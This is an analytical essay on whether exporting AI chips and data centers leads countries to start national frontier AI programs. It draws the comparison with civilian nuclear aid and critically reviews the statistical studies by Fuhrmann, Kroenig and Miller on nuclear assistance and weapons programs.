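# Do exported AI chips and data centers lead countries to build their own frontier AI? The comparison with civilian nuclear aid

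## The argument and the background it needs

Civilian nuclear assistance is nuclear technology, material or training that one state supplies to another for peaceful use. The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and others supplied a great deal of it from the 1950s on, and some recipients, including India, later built nuclear weapons. Scholars have argued for decades over whether this assistance made recipients more likely to build weapons.

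A similar question now arises about artificial intelligence. Does a country that receives AI assistance become more likely to start a national frontier program? AI assistance here means the chips, data centers, cloud access, model weights, training and engineering help that suppliers, most of them American, sell or give to other countries. A national frontier program is a state-backed effort to train the country's own models, under its own control, at or near the best capability available anywhere. The trade in AI assistance is large and growing. On 14 July 2026, the US Department of Commerce lifted its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* recounts.

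### Atoms for Peace

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology in *Atoms for Peace* (1953), his speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The nuclear powers would give part of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency, which would guard it and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and, as a special purpose, electricity for the "power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower also told the Assembly that the nuclear knowledge several nations then possessed would eventually reach others, "possibly all others".

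Much of the help that followed went directly from one state to another under nuclear cooperation agreements, the treaty-level deals that permit such transfers. The United States paid for research reactors around the world, with Japan among the earliest recipients, according to a history by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. The history quotes a national security memorandum, written about fifteen years after the speech, which stated that Washington had more to gain than to lose from association with its friends' peaceful nuclear ambitions. The memorandum listed "inhibiting the proliferation of nuclear weapons" among the gains. The officials who ran the program therefore expected it to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and the claim that it sped up that spread implies they were wrong about the direction of its effect.

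They could get it wrong because much of the technology serves both purposes. Uranium ore contains very little uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need, so most users have to enrich it. Matthew Fuhrmann's *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008) puts reactor fuel at around 2 to 3 percent uranium-235 and weapons-grade material at 90 percent or more. Although weapons-grade material is some thirty times as concentrated, making it takes far less than thirty times the work, and a country that can enrich uranium for reactors is well on its way to enriching it for weapons. Some civilian reactors even ran on the richer material. The early American exports used low-enriched fuel, but designers who wanted more power soon turned to highly enriched uranium, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2017)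 explains.

Plutonium is another route to a bomb. Inside a reactor, neutrons from the chain reaction attach to uranium-238 in the fuel and turn some of it into plutonium. A chemical treatment called reprocessing separates the plutonium from the spent fuel so that it can be used in a reactor or a bomb. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, using a research reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States.

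Trained people are also dual-use. A civilian program teaches its staff to handle radioactive material, make fuel and run control systems. It also gives them experience in metallurgy and neutronics (the study of how neutrons behave in fissile material), both of which a weapons designer needs.

### Training and running an AI model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. The developer sets the weights through training, which involves feeding the model text or other data, measuring the error in its predictions, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeating this across trillions of words. Running the model to answer queries, called inference, does not change the weights.

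Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few such multiplications at a time, while graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar specialised chips do thousands at once and have fast memory to keep them supplied. Training and inference therefore compete for the same hardware.

The two differ enormously in scale. A common rule of thumb for a simple model is two arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) when the model runs, and six when it trains. Take a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data:

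- Training needs 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A chip that managed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would take about 190 years. Ten thousand such chips, perfectly coordinated, would take a week.
- An answer of 1,000 tokens needs 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, a fraction of a second's work for one chip.

Real chips fall well short of these speeds, and the largest recent models took far more computation than this one. Still, the arithmetic shows that the comparison with reactors fits large clusters better than small ones. A few hundred chips can serve a ministry or a hospital system but will never train a frontier model, while tens of thousands, wired closely together, can do either. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Winter-Levy (2024) likewise notes that inference may need fewer cutting-edge GPUs than training. Chips are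 also only one ingredient. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, lists training data, algorithms and power-hungry data centers as well.

### What "sovereign AI" means

"Sovereign AI" is a loose label for national control over some part of AI, whether data, infrastructure, models or rules. Hanna Dohmen and Sam Bresnick, in a collection from the Oxford Semiconductor Conference (2026), divide it into computing infrastructure, data and models. They consider full independence out of reach for most countries because of cost and technology. They see "hybrid sovereignty" emerging, in which a country avoids relying on any single foreign supplier for hardware, uses openly released models, and keeps local control over its data and how it deploys AI.

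CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that in February 2026 delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration defining AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. CNAS advises American exporters to take this seriously and to offer such buyers security, resilience, openness and partnership, all of which a country could have without training a model. Sellers have a reason to prefer a looser meaning of sovereignty, since a chip company can supply the hardware and call the result sovereign regardless of who made the models that run on it. A purchase under this label is therefore poor evidence that the buyer wants a national frontier program.

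### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the argument runs as follows. The fifth premise is really its conclusion.

1. Civilian nuclear assistance raised the likelihood of weapons pursuit, meaning serious steps toward a bomb, such as a cabinet-level decision. This fails if aided countries were no likelier to seek weapons than unaided ones with similar enemies, wealth and ambitions.
2. It did so by building expertise, equipment and constituencies. A constituency here is a group inside the country, such as an agency, a company or a body of scientists, that gains from a program and argues for enlarging it. If the countries that sought the bomb relied on separate people and separate plants, and their civilian nuclear establishments never pressed for it, the premise is wrong.
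3. AI assistance builds the counterparts of these things. The premise falls if exports leave behind what a country needs to run other people's models and little that would help it train its own.
4. Dependence on suppliers, monitoring and cost do not cancel the effect. They would cancel it if governments held back because a supplier could detect a training run or cut off the chips, or if the price ruled out a program whatever help had come before.
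5. So AI assistance makes national frontier programs more likely. Even with the other four in place, this is false if refusing the help would have driven countries toward their own programs at least as hard.

On the first premise, *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programs, especially under security threats. *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues 2010) responded to that paper. Fuhrmann explains in his dissertation that the claim is about probabilities, so it can hold even if a few countries abstain. Germany and Japan, which critics of the general idea often cite because they have the technical means to build a bomb but never did, are therefore weak evidence against it.

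The fourth premise looks the most vulnerable, because people who want to promote AI exports rely on its being false. Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, wants the United States to export lasting dependence on American technology, and warns that buyers who receive a useless product might develop their own. On that view, good assistance takes the place of a national program. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* doubts that chips create such strong dependence. It points out that Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open-source models, and that many Western companies run Chinese models on American chips. This shows that buyers of American chips can still choose among models, but not that they will pay to build their own, and a good free model from abroad may be a reason not to.

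The nuclear history in premises 1 and 2 could show that peaceful help moved states toward nuclear weapons, but whether AI help moves countries toward frontier models depends on evidence about AI. The two goals also differ, because nearly all countries have promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons, while no treaty forbids training a frontier model. A government that wants a frontier model can announce it, raise money for it and seek help openly.

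### Capability, desire and selection

"Aid leads to programs" can mean three things. Aid may make a program easier (capability), make a state want a program it had not wanted (desire), or go to states that already want one (selection). With selection, the aid and the program appear together although neither caused the other.

Fuhrmann's dissertation separates capability from desire by testing two hypotheses, that accumulated aid makes states more likely to begin nuclear weapons programs and that it makes them more likely to acquire the weapons. The first hypothesis rests on technological momentum, the idea that having a technology and its experts pushes a state toward further uses it had not planned. Fuhrmann quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Manhattan Project, as saying in 1954 that once he saw how to make the weapon, it was clear that one had to at least make it.

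Selection is the awkward possibility, and some of the best evidence for it also comes from Fuhrmann. He found that states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* argues that suppliers help their allies, their enemies' enemies, and, if the supplier is a democracy, other democracies. A country with a dangerous enemy may therefore attract aid and want a bomb for the same reason.

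An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose 20 of 100 countries want a program, and half of those 20 start one, with or without aid. None of the other 80 does. Suppliers favor the countries that want a program, helping 16 of those 20 but only 16 of the other 80. Then 8 of the 32 aided countries start programs (25 percent), compared with 2 of the 68 unaided ones (3 percent). Aided countries look more than eight times as likely to start a program, even though the aid had no effect.

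The same suspicion applies to AI. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study by Georgetown University's research center CSET, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates became early partners of the United States because they combined geopolitical urgency, state money to invest and centralized government with commercial appeal to American firms. Those are also the traits one would expect in a country that meant to build its own models anyway.

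What a supplier should do depends on which of the three is at work. If aid only supplies capability, refusing it slows a determined government without changing its mind. If aid creates the desire, an early refusal could prevent a program that nobody had yet planned. If selection is the whole explanation, a refusal prevents nothing and may lose the supplier the influence that aid would have brought. All three can be true of one country, and intentions are hard to observe even up close. The US GAO's *Difficulties in Determining if Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* concluded that nobody could accurately estimate the training's contribution, and that there was no way to ascertain what the trainees intended or what motivated their governments.

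### Who has made the comparison before

Writers on AI policy often draw on nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that do this, on subjects from the secrecy of the Manhattan Project to the safety regulation of power plants. Two come close to the question here. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) is explicitly modeled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program. Under the proposal, participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict essential inputs to states that stay out. Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024) compare chips with uranium as a physical input that governments can control, but they acknowledge that chips are harder to detect and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Both works propose ways to govern AI, and Hatz describes none of the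 43 as a test of whether peaceful assistance leads countries to start national programs.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the analogy altogether, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and too different from nuclear technology to base policy on the comparison. This is a strong objection to copying nuclear institutions, but a weaker one to a claim about engineers, equipment and lobbies, because general-purpose technologies create those too.

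Winter-Levy discusses the worry about AI exports without comparing them to civilian nuclear aid. He describes the view that exporting large computing clusters and advanced model weights could let more powers join the frontier, turning a race between the United States and China into one among three, four or more, with less room for testing and safeguards. He contrasts this with the view that AI resembles electricity more than the atomic bomb and will spread gradually whatever exporters do.

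A brief web search turned up no study that measures whether AI assistance makes national frontier programs more likely, though it could easily have missed one. A statistical test modeled on the nuclear research would have little data so far. Fuhrmann had half a century of cooperation agreements and about twenty weapons programs to work with, but large exports of AI chips are only a few years old.

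## The finding that civilian nuclear aid led to weapons programs

To try to settle the long argument over civilian nuclear aid, Matthew Fuhrmann assembled data for his 2008 dissertation on more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. The data supported his hypotheses that countries with more agreements were more likely to start weapons programs and more likely to acquire weapons. His 2009 article, *Spreading Temptation*, makes the same two claims. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, cites that article and Fuhrmann's 2012 book *Atomic Assistance* for this finding, though Miller's own test of nuclear energy programs points the other way.

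### What Fuhrmann counted

Fuhrmann started with a list of nuclear agreements compiled by the political scientist James Keeley. He consulted their texts and other records to work out who was supplying what to whom, and kept only the agreements that allowed a transfer of technology, material or knowledge. For each country and year, he counted all the agreements so far in which the country was the recipient. The total never falls, because a country keeps what it has learned. Fuhrmann points out that after Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, Iraq still had the knowledge that France and other suppliers had provided.

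The number of agreements is a rough measure of aid. An agreement to train a few scientists counts as much as one to build a power reactor. Governments can also sign an agreement and then trade very little.

Fuhrmann took the dates of weapons programs from two earlier studies, one by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) and one by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007). He ran his tests with each set of dates because the two disagree. Singh and Way date the start of Iraq's program to 1982, while Jo and Gartzke date it to 1973. Libya appears only on Singh and Way's list, and Romania, Sweden, Taiwan and Yugoslavia appear only on Jo and Gartzke's.

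Either way, there are few weapons programs to study. By Singh and Way's dates, only thirteen countries started one between 1950 and 2000: France, China, Israel, India, Libya, South Korea, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina, Brazil, North Korea, Iraq and Iran. France started in 1954 and China in 1955, too soon after Eisenhower's speech for either to have received much peaceful aid.

Fuhrmann also needed to allow for other reasons why a country might want a bomb or be able to build one. He took these control variables from Singh and Way:

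- Wealth and industry: income per person, its square (in case the effect of wealth levels off), and whether the country made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity.
- Security: whether it had a long-running rival, how many militarized disputes it had been in per year over the previous five years, and whether a nuclear-armed great power had promised to defend it.
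- Politics and trade: how democratic the country was, whether it was becoming more so, the share of democracies in the world, how much it traded relative to its income, and whether that trade was growing.

In some versions he added whether the country belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and whether it had received sensitive nuclear assistance. Such assistance means help with enrichment or reprocessing plants, help with weapon design, or the supply of significant quantities of weapons-grade material.

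### How the model works

Fuhrmann used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method that medical researchers often use to study how long patients survive. Here the "patients" are countries and the event is the start of a weapons program. The clock starts in 1950. A country stays in the data for as long as it has no program and leaves once it starts one. The hazard rate is the chance of starting in a given year among the countries that have not yet started, and the model assumes that

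hazard = baseline × e<sup>b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …</sup>

Each x is a fact about the country in that year, such as its number of agreements, and each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. The baseline can change from year to year but is the same for every country in a given year.

Each time a country starts a program, the method compares it with the other countries that could have started one that year. It picks the coefficients that make the actual starters most likely overall. Suppose three countries could start a program in the same year and are alike except that A has received no agreements, B 10 and C 20. If the coefficient on agreements were 0.1, their hazards would be in the proportion 1 to 2.7 to 7.4. Given that one of them started a program that year, the chance that it was C would be 67 percent, and the chance that it was A would be 9 percent. If the coefficient were zero, each would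 have a one-in-three chance.

Countries accumulate agreements over the decades, so comparing early years with late ones could confuse the effect of aid with that of some other change in the world. The Cox model largely avoids this problem by comparing countries within the same year. But two countries with similar control variables may still have differed in how much they wanted a bomb, and the model cannot adjust for that difference.

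### The size of the effect

With the Singh and Way dates and controls, the dissertation's coefficient on agreements is 0.106. Since e<sup>0.106</sup> is about 1.11, one more agreement raises the hazard of starting a program by 11 percent. Other changes in a country's circumstances have much larger estimated effects:

| Change | Effect on the hazard, Singh and Way dates | Effect on the hazard, Jo and Gartzke dates |
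|---|---|---|
| One more agreement | +11% | +12% |
| One more militarized dispute a year | +51% | +31% |
| Passing the industrial threshold | +325% | +236% |
| Having a long-running rival | +868% | +751% |

These rows are not quite comparable, because a country either has a rival or does not, whereas it can sign dozens of agreements. Using the first set of dates, about 21 agreements have the same estimated effect as having a rival, and about 14 have the same effect as passing the industrial threshold. The average country had signed about 15 as a recipient by 2000. If the estimate is right, aid over several decades could matter as much as a country's industry.

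Fuhrmann illustrates the effect with Argentina, which had received 15 agreements by 1968 and 23 by 1978, the year its program began according to Singh and Way's dates. He says that its hazard was 88 percent higher in 1978 than in 1968, which is eight times the 11 percent increase for one agreement. But effects in a Cox model multiply, so eight more agreements at a coefficient of 0.106 multiply the hazard by e<sup>0.848</sup>, or about 2.33, and the increase should be about 133 percent. This figure compares Argentina in 1978 with the same country in the same year with eight fewer agreements. It applies to the change since 1968 only if the baseline hazard and Argentina's other circumstances stayed the same, and they may have changed in ten years.

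Even a large percentage increase can leave a small risk. In the data, roughly one weapons program started for every 500 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). At that rate, a country would have about a 4 percent chance of starting a program over twenty years. Multiplying its yearly risk by 2.33 would raise that chance to between 8 and 9 percent, so most countries that received heavy aid would still not start one.

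The estimate is also uncertain. In the model that gives 11 percent, the coefficient is significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that if aid made no difference, chance alone would produce an estimate this far from zero between 5 and 10 percent of the time. The standard error of 0.054 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 24 percent for each agreement. The Jo and Gartzke dates give a slightly larger coefficient, 0.109, which is significant at the 5 percent level. Getting such similar results from two sets of dates that include different countries helps Fuhrmann's case. He also reports virtually identical results from a logit model, another standard method for yes-or-no outcomes.

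A more serious problem is that the model has twelve variables but at most thirteen program starts. An old rule of thumb is to have about ten events per variable. With so few starts, one or two countries can change a coefficient substantially, and the usual significance tests become unreliable. Adding country-years without a start does little to help.

### Why the controls matter so much

Without control variables, the coefficient on agreements is 0.017, or less than 2 percent per agreement. Adding the controls makes it six times as large. This increase needs an explanation, because controls more often shrink a correlation by removing the part due to other causes.

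The list of recipients suggests why aid appears to matter more once the model controls for wealth and rivalry. Much of the aid went to rich countries at peace with their neighbors, which rarely wanted a bomb. Japan had received 122 agreements by 2000, Italy 112 and Belgium 93, and none of the three appears on either list of weapons programs. Luxembourg received 63, compared with India's 39. Seven of the thirteen countries that started programs by Singh and Way's dating (Iran, Iraq, Israel, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa) are missing from the dissertation's list of the thirty largest recipients, so each had at most 22 agreements. With the controls, the model compares Argentina or India with countries in similar circumstances rather than with Luxembourg.

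That is reasonable, and the larger coefficient may well be closer to the truth, but the finding then depends heavily on how well the controls describe each country's circumstances. It also depends on the assumption that every agreement multiplies the hazard by the same amount. Under that assumption, a coefficient of 0.106 implies that Japan's 122 agreements made its hazard some 400,000 times what it would have been with none, which is not credible. At most, the 11 percent describes the effect of a few agreements on countries that have received a modest number, and later agreements must add much less.

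### Acquiring a bomb, and the role of threats

The dissertation repeats the analysis for the acquisition of a first nuclear weapon. One more agreement raises the hazard of acquiring one by 12 percent using Singh and Way's dates and by 8 percent using Jo and Gartzke's. Fuhrmann takes this as support for his second hypothesis, that aid helps countries succeed at building a bomb as well as encouraging them to try.

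The result gives less support to that hypothesis than it seems to. The test covers all countries without nuclear weapons, whether or not they were trying to build them. If aid made countries more likely to start programs, more aided countries would end up with bombs, even if aid did nothing to help those programs succeed. Separating the two effects requires comparing only countries that already have programs.

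There are also even fewer cases, since only seven countries acquired a first weapon between 1950 and 2000 by Singh and Way's dates, and the model again has twelve variables. Some results are bizarre. Passing the industrial threshold appears to raise the hazard of acquisition by 16,200 percent, whereas Singh and Way estimated 2,340 percent with a model that lacked only the count of agreements. When adding one variable changes another's effect this much, the sizes of the effects mean little, although their direction may still be right.

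Fuhrmann's published article adds the condition that aid matters most for countries facing security threats. This could be true in two ways. Aid might multiply every country's chance of starting a weapons program by the same amount, which would add more risk where the chance is already high. Suppose a country without a rival has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a program in a given year. On the dissertation's estimates, the same country with a rival has a chance of nearly 10 in 1,000. Eight more agreements would add about 1 in 1,000 to the chance without a rival and 13 in 1,000 to the chance with one. Alternatively, threatened countries might respond more strongly to aid, so that the multiplier is larger for them. Suppliers have the same reason for caution in both cases, because most of the risk comes from helping countries with dangerous enemies.

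The larger effect in threatened countries fits the idea that they already had a reason to want nuclear weapons, and that aid made a program cheap and practical enough to begin. Aid would then turn a vague wish into a decision, which is more than supplying the means but less than creating the desire. The pattern fits less well with Oppenheimer's remark, which suggests that mastering the technology is enough to make a country want a bomb. If it were, Belgium and Japan should have been among the first to try.

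### Which kinds of aid

Fuhrmann argues in the article that even training scientists or providing research reactors raises the risk of proliferation, and that "'Proliferation-proof' nuclear assistance does not exist". The dissertation's evidence for this is indirect, because its models add all the agreements together and don't estimate separate coefficients for training or research reactors. Fuhrmann reasons that the most dangerous transfers cannot account for the whole effect, because the total still matters after he controls for sensitive assistance. That may be so, but power reactors or fuel technology could account for the rest, with training contributing nothing.

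Matthew Kroenig reached a narrower conclusion in *Importing the Bomb* (2009). He argues that countries gain technical and strategic advantages from importing nuclear materials and technology from more advanced nuclear states, and finds that sensitive transfers are an important determinant of proliferation. Only twelve countries had received such transfers since 1950, according to Fuhrmann, who draws on Kroenig's data. One was Israel, which received help from France between 1958 and 1965. Kroenig found no support for the claim that ordinary civilian aid helped countries acquire weapons.

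Kroenig and Fuhrmann disagree partly because they measured civilian aid differently. Kroenig used a yes-or-no variable that changes from no to yes in the first year a country receives help building a research or power reactor. By this measure, a country with one small research reactor has received as much aid as Japan. Fuhrmann thinks this may be why Kroenig found no effect, since the variable ignores any aid that accumulates afterward. Fuhrmann's own measure, a count of agreements, has the opposite fault because it gives the hundredth agreement as much weight as the first. Neither measure records how much equipment arrived or how many people learned to use it.

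Fuhrmann's and Kroenig's results mostly agree on sensitive assistance. When Fuhrmann adds Kroenig's variable to his own model of acquisition, the coefficient is 2.046 with the Singh and Way dates and 1.721 with the Jo and Gartzke dates, which means that a country that has received sensitive assistance has between five and eight times the hazard of acquiring a bomb. The coefficient on ordinary agreements stays positive and significant, though only at the 10 percent level with the Singh and Way dates. Fuhrmann finds no robust effect of sensitive assistance on starting a program. He infers that accumulated ordinary aid matters for both starting a program and acquiring a bomb, while the most sensitive transfers matter mainly for acquisition.

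This pattern makes sense because producing the fissile material is by far the hardest part of building a bomb, and a supplied enrichment or reprocessing plant removes that obstacle. Such a plant would help a government that has already decided to build a bomb more than it would encourage other recipients to start a program. With only twelve recipients, however, an effect on starting a program could easily go undetected.

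Kroenig was also one of the four scholars who responded to *Spreading Temptation* in the 2010 correspondence, along with Bluth, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor. He shares Fuhrmann's view that supply matters, but someone can accept that outside help spreads nuclear weapons and still doubt that training programs and research reactors do.

In their 2014 article *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied a different channel of aid, the technical cooperation program of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which grew out of Eisenhower's proposal. The program gives member states equipment, training and expert advice. According to Miller's summary, they found that states are more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons when they receive the agency's technical aid on the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. The agency has no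 military allies to reward, so the result is less likely to reflect suppliers choosing countries with dangerous enemies. But recipients choose what to ask for, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle.

Brown and Kaplow's result is closer to Kroenig's than to Fuhrmann's broadest claim, since enrichment and reprocessing are both parts of the fuel cycle. Miller lists their article and Kroenig's 2010 book *Exporting the Bomb* among the statistical works that touch on nuclear energy programs themselves, and he notes that these works often find a surprisingly weak link to proliferation. The evidence is therefore stronger for help with making fissile material than for civilian nuclear help in general. This distinction matters for the comparison with AI, because few AI exports would raise the concern if only the nearest equivalent of an enrichment plant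 counts, but most might if any help that builds expertise counts.

Fuhrmann also concludes that the IAEA's safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to catch diversions of nuclear material, are not enough to keep peaceful and military uses apart. His results cannot show how well safeguards work, because his models do not compare aid with safeguards to aid without them. The link between aid and weapons might have been far stronger without inspections.

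### Whether the ambition came before the aid

The most important objection to all these findings is selection bias. Fuhrmann found that aid tended to go to countries already pursuing weapons, and that countries that had signed the NPT were less likely to receive nuclear technology. He describes civilian programs as "fig leaves" for efforts to acquire weapons. If suppliers favored countries that were already more likely to seek weapons, as his findings suggest, the correlation between aid and weapons overstates the effect of aid.

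Pakistan's conflict with India may have both given it a reason to want a bomb and brought it Chinese help. Fuhrmann cites an explanation that China's nuclear exports to Pakistan were an attempt to tie down India, the rival of both countries. The models control for rivalry, but only by recording whether a country has at least one rival, so a rivalry that threatens a country's survival counts the same as a much milder one. The disputes variable captures some of the difference, but not how frightened a government was.

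The Cox model partly guards against reverse causation. A country leaves the data when its weapons program begins, so aid it receives afterward cannot count as a cause. This works only if the start dates are right. Iraq reached nuclear agreements with France in 1974 and Italy in 1975. Both count toward Fuhrmann's case if Iraq's program began in 1982, as Singh and Way date it, but neither counts if it began in 1973, as Jo and Gartzke date it. The overall result holds with either set of dates, so it does not depend on Iraq alone. But governments usually consider a bomb for some time before they take the steps that these datasets count as the start of a program, and any aid they seek in that period will look like a cause.

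Fuhrmann's main reply to the objection is to estimate two equations together, one for how many agreements a country has received and one for whether it is pursuing weapons, with each outcome helping to predict the other. This requires something that affects aid but has no other connection with weapons. The price of oil is one candidate, since expensive oil makes reactors more attractive even to a country that has no interest in a bomb. The method replaces each country's actual aid with the amount predicted from such outside factors. If predicted aid still goes with weapons pursuit, the link cannot come from countries getting aid because they wanted a bomb.

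The coefficient on agreements in the weapons equation is positive and statistically significant on both sets of dates, at 1.70 on the Singh and Way dates and 0.568 on the Jo and Gartzke dates. These coefficients come from a different kind of model and do not translate into percentage changes in the hazard. The first is about three times the second, which suggests that the size of the effect is poorly known, but the effect is in the direction Fuhrmann predicted. He found the same direction with a second method, which measures only whether a country received any agreement in a given year.

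The strength of this evidence depends on the outside factors, and most of them look unsuitable. They include whether the country is a rival of a superpower, whether it has signed the NPT, and how many nuclear-related resources it already has, such as uranium deposits and nuclear engineers. Each of these could affect the pursuit of weapons directly. A rival of the United States may attract aid from America's other opponents and also want a bomb to deter America, and the method would then wrongly attribute the effect of the rivalry to the aid. Fuhrmann's own Cox model treats NPT membership as a direct influence on whether countries start weapons programs, and with the Singh and Way dates, membership lowers the hazard by about 90 percent. Yet the weapons equation in this later test leaves NPT membership out.

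The factors that look less connected with weapons are also less useful for estimating the effects of aid. The price of oil is the same for every country in a given year, so it cannot explain why one country received more aid than another. Oil exports do vary between countries, but elsewhere in the dissertation Fuhrmann finds no significant tendency for oil producers to receive more nuclear aid, and little can be learned about the effects of aid from a factor that barely influences it. Energy demand may be the best of these factors, although Fuhrmann measures it by energy production capacity per person, which partly reflects how industrialized a country is.

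Hidden ambition would not have to be widespread to produce an effect as large as the one in the Argentine example. Suppose that aid does nothing, but that some governments privately want a bomb and the statistical controls miss this. Wanting a bomb makes these governments ten times as likely to start a program, which is about the estimated effect of having a rival. If 40 percent of heavily aided countries had such governments, compared with 10 percent of lightly aided ones, the heavily aided group would start programs at 2.4 times the rate of the other. Eight agreements appear to multiply the hazard by slightly less, 2.33. The 10 and 40 percent figures are invented, and nobody knows the real gap, but Fuhrmann's finding that aid flowed toward countries already pursuing weapons makes some gap likely.

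## The finding that nuclear power programs rarely did

Miller studied the years 1954 to 2000 and did not find that nuclear power programs pushed countries toward the bomb. If civilian programs had this effect, it should be easy to see in countries with power reactors. A power reactor is the largest piece of nuclear technology that most countries ever buy. It makes plutonium, employs nuclear engineers, and gives the government a legitimate reason to ask for enrichment or reprocessing plants.

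### What Miller compared

Fuhrmann had counted agreements, many of which covered training or research. Miller instead recorded whether each country had a power reactor operating or under construction in each year, leaving out research reactors. He began with 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, because no earlier weapons program could have followed one. His dates for weapons pursuit come from an updated version of Singh and Way's list. He matched each year's reactors with the weapons programs that began a year later, which reduces the risk of treating a reactor as the cause of a weapons program when the government had ordered it for that program.

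Miller reports percentages and country-years, and multiplying them gives the number of weapons programs behind each figure:

| Energy program | Country-years | Weapons programs started | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

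Countries with operating reactors appear slightly less likely to start a weapons program than countries without them, but the difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.70). When reactors under construction count too, countries with reactors appear two and a half times as likely to start one, and that difference is close to significant (p = 0.10).

The first comparison depends on one country, Argentina, which was the only one to start a weapons program while it had an operating power reactor. Pakistan started its program eleven months before its first power reactor began operating. If that reactor had begun operating a couple of years sooner, the yearly chance of starting a weapons program would have been about 0.34 percent with an operating reactor and 0.23 percent without one, reversing the apparent effect.

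Counts this small are compatible with very different effects. If the starts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the first comparison runs from 0.02 to more than 4 times the risk without a reactor. For the second, it runs from about 0.6 to 8.5 times. Both intervals include Fuhrmann's estimate for eight additional agreements, a multiplier of 2.33, so Miller's raw figures neither show an effect nor rule out one as large as Fuhrmann's.

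### Allowing for wealth and industry

Countries that build power reactors tend to be richer and more industrialized, which could make them more likely to seek weapons for reasons unrelated to the reactors. Miller adjusts for this with logit models, which estimate how much each factor multiplies the odds of an event. He uses three measures of an energy program (a reactor operating or under construction, a reactor operating, and the number of reactors operating) and runs three models for each. The first model controls only for the passage of time, the second adds income and industrial capacity, and the third adds political conditions such as rivalries and alliances.

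None of the nine estimates differs significantly from zero at the 95 percent level. With the broadest measure and controls for income and industry, an energy program multiplies the odds of seeking weapons by 1.4, while industrial capacity multiplies them by 7.24. For a country with a 0.2 percent chance of starting a weapons program each year, a multiplier of 1.4 would raise the chance over twenty years from about 4 percent to about 5.5 percent.

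Miller left nuclear agreements, sensitive assistance and NPT membership out of these models because an energy program might lead to weapons through them, for instance by giving a country an excuse to import a reprocessing plant. Controlling for them would hide part of the effect. Leaving them out made a link easier to find, which makes his negative result more convincing. The result also holds with Jo and Gartzke's dates for weapons programs, once the models control for income and industry.

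He concedes that weapons programs and energy programs are both rare, which makes any effect hard to detect. He writes that he would worry more if the estimates were large and positive with wide margins of error, but seven of the nine are negative. The broadest measure gives positive estimates in its first two models, so six of the seven negative ones must come from the two measures of operating reactors. The only weapons program in those six models is Argentina's, so they are not independent evidence.

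### The countries behind the figures

Miller lists 28 countries that had nuclear energy programs and never pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Several of them, including Finland, Japan, Sweden, Ukraine and both Germanys, were in dangerous regions. The list shows that a country can have a power program without seeking the bomb, but it includes some questionable cases. Seven of the 28 inherited their reactors when they became independent, and four never got a reactor running. Jo and Gartzke count Romania, Sweden and Yugoslavia, which are all on the list, as having had weapons programs. The list also can't establish that reactors make no difference, because most countries without reactors never sought weapons either.

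The order in which countries sought weapons and started energy programs is more informative. *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a policy brief by Miller (2017), counts more than fifteen countries that have sought weapons since the mid-1950s, of which only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan had energy programs first. (The percentages in the table are consistent with only four, perhaps because of the one-year gap between reactors and weapons programs.) France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began building power reactors after they started seeking weapons. Australia, China, Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Libya and Syria had no energy program while they were seeking weapons.

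Even these five cases are open to dispute. Scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever intended to build a bomb. Iran began building a power reactor at Bushehr in 1975, but during its war with Iraq it suspended the work and started its weapons program. Miller doubts that a dormant project should count. In the simplest model with the broadest measure, removing Iran lowers the odds ratio from about 2.7 to 2.1 and raises the p-value from 0.09 to 0.26.

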